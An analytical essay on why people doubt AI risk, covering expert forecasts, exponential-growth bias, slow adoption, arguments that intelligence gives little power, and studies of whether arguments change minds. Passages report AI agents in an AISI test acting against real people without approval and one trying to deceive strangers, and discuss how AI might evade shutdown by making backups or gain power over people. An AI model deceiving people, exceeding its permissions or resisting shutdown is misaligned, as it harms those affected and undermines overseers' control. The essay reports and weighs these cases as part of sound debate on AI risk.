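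Experts disagreed widely about whether human-level AI was close. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

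The panel has already made one large forecasting error. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Mowshowitz also reports, in *AI #196*, that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude that November.

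Forecasters gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, so the fact that it happened does not refute them, but its early timing is surprising. If the chance had been the same every year, their forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by September 2026. Still, mathematics is among the fields where AI improves fastest, so this miss is weaker evidence that the panel's other forecasts predict dates that are too late.

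The panel's 2025 report stated that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting every human software engineer and developing new cures for cancer. The blogger titotal, following up another forum user's criticism, showed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer that question with 36%.

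One forecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking people to predict the panel's verdict, because it can score such predictions later. It also replied that its main findings had plenty of other support. Both points are fair, but the 23% is not a usable estimate of the probability experts assign to rapid progress.

People who follow AI for a living also have trouble predicting the pace of progress. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this guess was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

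### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists have known for half a century that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In experiments like this, two thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Wagenaar and Timmers found the same error in 1979 with duckweed spreading across a pond.

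The bias matters outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans pictured the spread of the coronavirus as a straight line. In that study, instructions to avoid the mistake did help, and they also increased support for social distancing. This is encouraging for communicators, but the participants were seeing the epidemic grow in the news every day.

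Forecasts based on METR's figures can differ widely depending on the method used. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026. The straight-line forecast adds about 1.3 hours a month, the average rise since March 2025.

| Method | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |
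| Straight line | about 43 hours | about 58 hours |

After one year, the three projected task lengths are nearly seven weeks, just over two weeks, and just over one week, counting 40 hours per week. None is a forecast, because each extends a pattern with no reason given for why it should continue. The starting figure is uncertain, and the one-hour figure that anchors the straight line comes from an older set of tasks. To confirm the highest figure, METR would also need tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks, with reliable human completion times. Even a correct projection would only describe tasks of one kind that AI completes half the time.

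A low guess about AI doesn't prove that someone has the bias, either. Wagenaar and Sagaria asked participants to continue a series with a clear pattern, whereas with AI, people disagree about whether the pattern will continue. Brookings rightly objects that exponential growth in a finite system has to end. METR replies that it sees no slowdown yet, but concedes that a curve that will level off looks exponential early on, so the data can't show where the levelling would begin. The public's estimate of 2037 might come from bad extrapolation or from a considered belief that progress will slow. Communicators can find out which by asking people what they think will slow it.

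### The bubble and slow adoption

Developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* half-seriously repeats the idea that METR's chart is holding up the world's stock markets. The serious version of the bubble objection is that if customers don't pay enough to cover this spending, investors will withdraw, nobody will build the next generation of models, and progress will stall well short of anything dangerous. Something similar happened in both earlier slumps in AI funding.

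Investors can overpay for a technology that works. American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the internet kept spreading. A similar crash would matter more for AI if its progress depends on ever-growing budgets, and the evidence on that conflicts. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the use of AI in research accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, a crash would slow AI considerably. Even on METR's account, the AI used in research is expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October.

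The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that society will adopt AI slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and changing how people and organisations work, which is slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial.

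Many experts agree with much of this. In the panel's eighth wave, 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 thought AI would most likely have the impact of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, by 2040. Companies are also cautious. After Mythos Preview's result in May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade American businesses to hand work over to AI.

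But slow adoption is not a good reason to doubt that AI will become capable, because a hospital that refuses to use a model doesn't change what the model can do. The delays are also shortest in the places that worry people most. AI companies use their own models immediately, and OpenAI's heaviest users roughly doubled their spending between September and October. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval. Slow adoption could limit how much of the economy depends on AI, and so how much control AI has. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much more useful as a claim about AI's power than as one about its capabilities.

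### A message from space

One answer to "not yet" is that people should prepare for powerful AI even if it is decades away. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines that humanity receives an email from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message. The joke works because nobody would treat 30 years as a reason to do nothing. Russell also rewrites Ng's comparison so that humanity is already working to move to Mars but hasn't considered what anyone will breathe there.

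Russell's alien email assumes that superintelligence will arrive, so it will not persuade a listener who thinks superintelligence is impossible. It suits people who think AI will become dangerous eventually, like some of those who wrote "not yet" to Rethink Priorities. It also saves the communicator from defending a date, which is valuable given how inaccurate past predictions have been.

Ng's supporters can still reply that preparing early is wasteful if nobody knows what to prepare for, and that safety methods designed for the AI of 2015 might have been useless for language models. This is a serious objection to some technical research, but a weaker one to training inspectors or negotiating a treaty, which take years whatever AI turns out to be like.

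The response to ozone depletion gives some idea of how long an international agreement can take. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that common chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, often held up as a model, in 1987. An agreement on AI that took as long from 2026 would arrive in 2039. The panel's experts gave a median 80% chance that general intelligence would come before 2100, and a 25% chance that, if it did, it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a one in five chance that the agreement would be too late, even though the panel's median date is 2050.

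## The objection that intelligence alone gives little power

Some people accept that AI will become extremely clever but still expect it to remain harmless. They argue that brilliant people often have little influence and that the most powerful people are rarely the best thinkers. In everyday conversation, people usually put the doubt more bluntly, saying that AI has no body, that it does only what someone programmed it to do, and that anyone can switch it off.

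### A machine without a body

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay replying to well-known sceptics, notes that newcomers to the debate often object that computers have no arms or legs. Few people volunteer this reason in surveys, but its appeal is obvious, since a computer without a body can't physically attack anyone.

The usual reply is that powerful people, such as generals and chief executives, act almost entirely by sending messages. An AI with an internet connection can send messages and run programs too, and if it gets money it can pay people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies may choose to put AIs in charge of fleets of robots. It also suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of human assistants in a laboratory. This assumes that the AI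 would already know what to ask them to do. The more modest claim that software can act through people and machines doesn't depend on that assumption.

A much stronger version of the objection is that an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who maintain it. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes its argument that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Swoboda and colleagues report that Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need people as people need oxygen-producing plants. In their view, only a fully automated economy would change that, and such an economy is a long way off.

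Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could acquire resources without human help, for example by trading on financial markets or breaking into computer networks. This doesn't answer the objection, because even an AI with trading profits would need someone to replace a failed server. The better answer is that an AI could rule people while depending on them, as kings ruled the farmers who fed them. The maintenance argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction but a poor reason to doubt a permanent loss of control. It also weakens as robots improve, which is why the same reader suggested banning robots that can do the physical work only people can do now.

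### Following its program

A commenter on an essay by the researcher Katja Grace wrote that if a flawed computer advised people to drop an atomic bomb, they could ignore it. The commenter was picturing a machine that gives advice and a programmer who decided in advance what advice it could give.

Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside a language model that determine what it does, and researchers can read only a little of what those numbers mean. The computer follows its instructions exactly, but those instructions are mostly for multiplying the numbers together, so reading them would not reveal whether the model will lie.

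In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and one agent tried to deceive strangers.

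Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was still pursuing a goal that people had chosen, so the sceptic is partly right. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, although agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. The test shows that choosing a system's goal doesn't determine how the system will pursue it. Whether an AI might come to pursue goals nobody chose is a separate question.

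### Switching it off

Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, gave the best-known version of this objection in 2016, in remarks that Swoboda and colleagues quote. He asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of how people might use it.

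AISI's experience is decent evidence that an off-switch can work. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert. But the misbehaviour had gone unnoticed for three days before that. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had built nothing to watch the test as it ran.

AISI could also stop easily, since nobody's business relied on those agents. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that the most powerful models run in companies' data centres, and that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Aguirre, in *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, expects that people may one day be no more able to turn off AI than they are to turn off social media or the internet. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on what makes a system hard to stop, lists dependence among the causes. It also lists speed,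 because people who have the switch won't reach it in time if a system gains power fast enough. The essay also raises the question of who "we" are in "we can switch it off". When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in 2023 to pause their largest training runs for six months, none did.

People can still switch off a technology they depend on, but doing so causes disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most services recovered within days. In 2020 governments closed much of their own economies because they were so afraid of a virus. People will accept enormous disruption to stop something once they agree that it is an emergency, but it is hard to agree in time. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor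 expect, the disruption from switching it off will also grow slowly.

A system that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to shut down. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence would make backups in advance. But frontier models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a copy could hide in far fewer places than an ordinary computer virus can.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that the most promising time to intervene is before such a computer exists, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system beforehand or agree to forbid it. Pinker's advice is also odd as reassurance, because he concedes that the machine would be dangerous and recommends what PauseAI campaigns for.

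### Alice in the Stone Age

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the most thorough argument that intelligence gives less power than people think. Communicators often say that humans dominate other animals because they are smarter, and that something smarter still would dominate humans. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, thinks this gets human history wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people discovered and passed on, and from the banks, laws and communications that let strangers work together.

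We should therefore not expect a machine as smart as one person to do much better than Alice on its own. A machine twice as smart as any person wouldn't get technology twice as good either, because each individual adds almost nothing to the shared stock of technology. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, was on the staff.

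Grace adds that an AI may lack most of what turns intelligence into influence. It can't vote, and it may have no property, allies or reputation. If its work earns money, the money goes to its owner. She cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage far short of world domination. She also argues that an AI acting alone should be compared with a person who has equally good AI as a tool.

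The obvious reply is that many copies of an AI can run at once. If a model matched a good engineer, thought ten times as fast and worked around the clock, one copy would do about 44 years of human work in a year, counting 2,000 working hours per person per year. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, about 7,000 copies could supply that much labour in a year. The speed is invented, but running many copies is realistic enough, since the Anthropic engineer's operating-system project ran more than 1,000. The calculation overstates what the copies could do, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, and thinking can't replace that work. Still, it removes most of the gap that Grace's comparison relies on.

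Copies also have to cooperate, and having more of them doesn't ensure that they will. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive field, and "supercooperative" if the average output per AI in a firm staffed only by AIs grows without limit as the firm grows. An AI could be supercompetent without being supercooperative, because a thousand such AIs might get in one another's way or all make the same mistake.

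Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so AI is at least as likely to outcompete people under her account of human success as under the usual one. But her account leads her to expect that AI of roughly human ability will enter the economy as a worker under other people's control, and gain power gradually, if at all. She concludes that existential risk is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

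She also makes an exception that helps explain AI's mathematical proofs in 2026. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, then society as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI to solve one is only slightly better than the best human, but it is ahead of everyone put together. The proofs are therefore a poor guide to fields where progress depends on the combined work of thousands of people.

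### Power that people choose to give

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. For example, a model might be able to diagnose every disease but have no licence to prescribe drugs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence blur this distinction. Kapoor argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems cannot have power in the world without human and institutional choices.

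Their later guide to the idea, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, becoming more intelligent wouldn't by itself give a model a bank account or a seat on a company's board.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. It relies on people limiting AI's power, and people can lift those limits. For example, a company has a reason to let AI approve its spending if a competitor already does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that humanity could keep power from AI, but not that humanity will. They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. That concession has become more important since METR estimated that AI accounts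 for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research.

AI can also exercise some kinds of power without permission. AISI's agents approached strangers without anyone's approval, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026, according to CyberScoop, that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September. These cases show that software can act in the world, but not that it can overcome people who are paying attention. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions. A human reviewer refused the most dangerous request, though AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being vigilant. OpenAI's agents did get into another firm's computers that year. In the criminal attacks, people supplied the motive and did most of the organising, and the centre thought good security practice would have stopped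 nearly all of them.

### What thinking cannot speed up

Extra intelligence helps only where there is room to do better, which Grace calls "headroom". Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and forks are already about as good as they can be. In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says he thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where people are limited by computation and a fast computer wins easily. In medical research, people are limited by knowledge that nobody has yet, and in writing, by the nature of the task itself.

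In scientific research, the time spent waiting for experiments could limit how much intelligence speeds up the work. If a project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments, an infinitely fast thinker would still need four years, so the work would go only 2.5 times as fast. Better thinkers might also shorten the waiting by choosing better experiments or running many at once, but they could not shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years.

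Prediction also has limits. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days. *The Power of Intelligence* applies this idea to superintelligence and questions the common assumption that its power would be practically unlimited. Even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would have to obey the laws of physics. But people routinely get around unpredictability by watching and correcting, as drivers do without foreseeing every bend in the road.

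Narayanan and Kapoor made their version of this claim testable. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One was the first AI to pass the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

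Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are sound. The human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. An earlier model's forecasts also correlated 0.994 with the market prices it could see, which suggests it copied them. Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals outscored the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and still led individual bots on a newer leaderboard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged in July 2026 that the very best people were still slightly ahead, but expected AI to catch up in about six months.

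If AI only matches good human forecasters, that won't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They think these forecasters are already close to the best possible with the available information, so on their view AI should catch up and then stop improving. If AI catches up with human teams and then keeps pulling ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the limit on forecasting accuracy. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

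### Chess engines and apes

Communicators like chess as an analogy because the result is so clear. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%. The best engines are rated roughly 800 points above the best human, although the two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable. People can therefore be confident that the engine will win without being able to predict its moves. Communicators use this to answer listeners who demand to know exactly how an AI would defeat humanity before believing that it could.

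Chess also bears on Grace's point about tools, since it is one field where "people with AI" have lost their advantage over AI alone. For some years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, a strong player helped by an engine could beat an engine alone, but today the human adds little or nothing.

Chess differs from a real conflict because both sides start with the same pieces, whereas humanity would start with the factories, the armies, the courts and the electricity supply. A grandmaster given an extra queen and rook would beat any engine. The board is also fully visible and the rules never change, while people who are losing to an AI could hide their plans or change the law. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) treats professional chess as a model for life with superhuman AI, and finds that engines have transformed the game's social dynamics and power structures. They have done so without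 any formal authority. People still organise the tournaments and own the computers, and the engines have no goal beyond the next move.

The other popular comparison is with animals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a typical version, in which humans control tigers "not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter", and might lose control to anything smarter than themselves. A fairly small difference between human brains and those of other apes led to humans deciding whether the other apes survive. The other apes' strength and long head start didn't prevent this, and humans didn't need to hate them to gain that power.

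The difference took a long time to matter. People have had much the same brains for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were modestly successful hunters. Their power grew when their numbers and shared knowledge did, as Grace's account would predict. She adds that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Carlsmith, who is much more worried about AI than Grace is, also attributes human power to cognitive abilities combined with inherited culture and technology. He stresses that computers don't share the brain's tight limits on size, energy and signalling speed.

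AI differs from early humans in ways that support both sides of the argument. It doesn't have to spend 300,000 years accumulating a culture, because developers train it on ours. But apes didn't build the first humans and couldn't inspect them or switch them off.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that human groups have often exploited relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. Hernán Cortés, for example, took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed much of the city's population. The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the case supports Grace's view that power comes from accumulated technology and cooperation. It gives less reassurance about the head start, since a small force of newcomers overcame one by recruiting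 people who had grievances of their own.

### How steeply power rises with ability

The 2017 paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* formally models the head-start problem. In its model, the stronger take from the weaker, and a new AI begins with no power. The AI must win resources from weaker people before it can take any from stronger ones, so its success depends on how far ability can substitute for the resources it lacks.

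A toy formula illustrates the disagreement: power = resources × abilityᵏ. An AI with a thousandth of humanity's resources and ten times its ability would have 1% of humanity's power if *k* is 1, 10% if *k* is 2, equal power if *k* is 3, and ten times as much if *k* is 4. Nobody has measured *k*, and it surely differs between chess, medicine and politics, so two people can agree about how clever AI will be and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how powerful that makes it.

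Public arguments usually skip the step from intelligence to power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found a recurring one in which AI surpasses humans, a vastly smarter being can predict and exploit weaker ones, and people therefore can't control it. The chain includes no estimate of how much smarter the AI would have to be. Swoboda and colleagues similarly reason from the definition of superintelligence to its ability to hack, persuade and evade, but the sceptic has already granted the intelligence and is asking whether it would give AI those abilities.

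People who doubt that intelligence alone gives much power should become more worried if AI agents that start with a small budget keep outgrowing firms whose staff use the same models as tools, or if new treatments start reaching patients much faster even though trials take as long as before. People who fear a takeover should become less worried if models improve greatly while elections, markets and wars turn out much as before, or if companies respond to alarming incidents by withdrawing profitable systems. Grace describes a reassuring world in which superb AI prosecutors face equally superb AI defence lawyers and better advertising soon meets better resistance.

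Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because a contest between opponents can stay lopsided for a long time and then reverse quickly. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points below a champion scores 1%, one rated 400 below scores 9%, an equal scores 50%, and one rated 400 above scores 91%. The champion would have felt safe while the program gained its first 400 points. The failure of AISI's agents in July 2026 is therefore less informative than the rate at which later models fail against equally careful people, which a single test can't measure.

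## Experiments on whether arguments change minds

A sound answer to a sceptic can still fail to persuade anyone. Since 2016, academics, bloggers and campaigners have tested how people respond to arguments for worrying about AI. Most studies were small, several had no comparison group, and people who want the public to worry ran many of them.

### One short argument

In 2024 AI Impacts polled Americans on its arguments for AI risk, partly to learn whether the public also disliked the ones its staff found weakest. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each person gave a p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a p(doom) again.

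In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. This small change might be due to chance. If 500 people split this way, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 15 even if the arguments had no effect.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), yet people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise, but readers may have found it convincing as a claim about music. Either way, ratings of how compelling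 an argument is seem to be a poor measure of whether it changes minds. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

The ranking of the arguments deserves little weight, because only about 45 people read each argument and, if they were typical, about 16 of them changed their answer. Arguments about human affairs getting out of hand raised p(doom) most, those about dangerous new agents came next, and the argument from expert opinion came last.

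The format of the question also affected the answers. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same point twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal.

In its first, smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 times. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. It didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Still, the result should worry communicators, because their listeners will eventually hear the other side. A commenter suggested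 following each counterargument with a reply, which would be closer to a real conversation.

None of this tests whether arguments change people's doubts that AI will become powerful, because the question began "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology". Someone who thinks such AI has a 2% chance of ever existing could truthfully answer 50%. An argument that raised the 2% to 80% would not change the 50%, unless it also changed what the person took "very advanced" to mean.

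Much larger experiments do suggest that brief texts have some effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about such risks. But concern differs from belief about what AI will be able to do, and the polls of 2025 and 2026 showed that one person can easily have both high concern and low expectations of AI's abilities.

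### An hour with a speaker

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's answers before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

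They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched across them. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

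That overstates the effect. The answer ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the median could only stay the same or jump. The mean, calculated from the range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one.

Newcomers moved most:

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
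|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people changing their minds, so it is no evidence that experts in general become less worried. The trend across the other rows is more convincing, and it makes sense that people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. But the survey asked about earlier reading only after the event, so someone who had just heard a lot of new material might decide they had previously known only "a little".

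The audience was also an unusual one for testing persuasion. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of that risk was 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience can't have included many people who thought AI would never become powerful.

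The study had no control group, and 40 people answered only the first survey. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing him, though the polling was anonymous. A similar event with a sceptical speaker would have been a useful comparison.

### Remembering AI and believing in the danger

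The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked people to list events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, in order of likelihood. The question didn't mention AI. Participants then read an article or watched a video about AI risk and made the list again. The group counted a participant as more aware if AI was new to the second list or ranked higher on it.

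The first study, in December 2022, had 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 for each of ten news items and videos. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that 26% to 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. Participants also estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction within the century, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised this estimate more than articles did.

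In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% of participants became more aware of the risk. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 points, and their concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest rise in the extinction estimate followed Yudkowsky's article in Time calling for AI development to be shut down.

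The list question has the advantage of not prompting people to think of AI before they watch the video, but the video itself then does so. Someone who has just watched seven minutes about AI ending the world will probably think of AI when asked what could end the world, whether or not the video convinced them.

The share who became "more aware" also leaves out anyone who moved the other way. By that measure, AI Impacts would have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of people and omitted the 15% who became less worried. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% avoids this problem because it is an average over everyone. That rise is five times the change AI Impacts found, but the extinction question didn't assume very advanced AI, the materials were longer, and there was no irrelevant video as a control for how far people would have moved anyway.

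The Existential Risk Observatory noticed that items from outlets people trusted, such as The Economist, tended to do better than items from Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN's was an interview with Stuart Russell, so the difference may have had nothing to do with trust. To test the effect of trust, the group would have to show the same article under different logos.

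### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports the most impressive result, but from the weakest design. In this pilot, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, spending about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned.

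Wilson hadn't asked the participants anything beforehand, so these figures are their own accounts of how their concern changed. The answer options were "less concerned", "no change", and "slightly", "moderately" or "much" more concerned. Three options report a rise and only one reports a fall, which suggests to participants that a rise is the normal answer. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who presumably knew what he hoped to find.

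Wilson's data can't support his conclusion that public opinion on the subject is "highly tractable". If people had answered the same question before and after reading the text, some of the 27% who said they were "slightly" more concerned might have given the same answer twice. Others may have meant that the text was worrying to read, as most texts about extinction are.

The studies that repeated a question found much smaller shares of people whose answers went up than the studies that relied on self-reports: 33% at Harvard after an hour and 20% in AI Impacts' main round. The comparison is loose because different people read different things in each study, but politeness alone would inflate self-reports. A repeated question records a change only if the person gives a different number. People may have forgotten their first number, so their answers can fall or rise by chance, whereas hardly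 anyone self-reports being "less concerned" by accident.

Asking the same question before and after can understate how much people changed their minds. Someone at Harvard who went from 45% to 55% would have ticked the same box twice. People may also stick to their first number to seem consistent. A study could measure how much people overstate their own change by asking them for a number before and after, then asking whether they thought they had changed.

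The pilot was also too small to rank the four texts. A story about humanity gradually losing control did best, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and a text about AI pursuing goals too literally did worst at 1.24, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Another text compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. This analogy explains well why a superintelligence might deceive us, but it doesn't address doubts that AI will become that capable, because the adult is far more capable than the child from the start.

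### Studies that asked about capability

The oldest experiment in this group is also one of the best. In 2016 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays did about equally well, and together they did better than the placebo.

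Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
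| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

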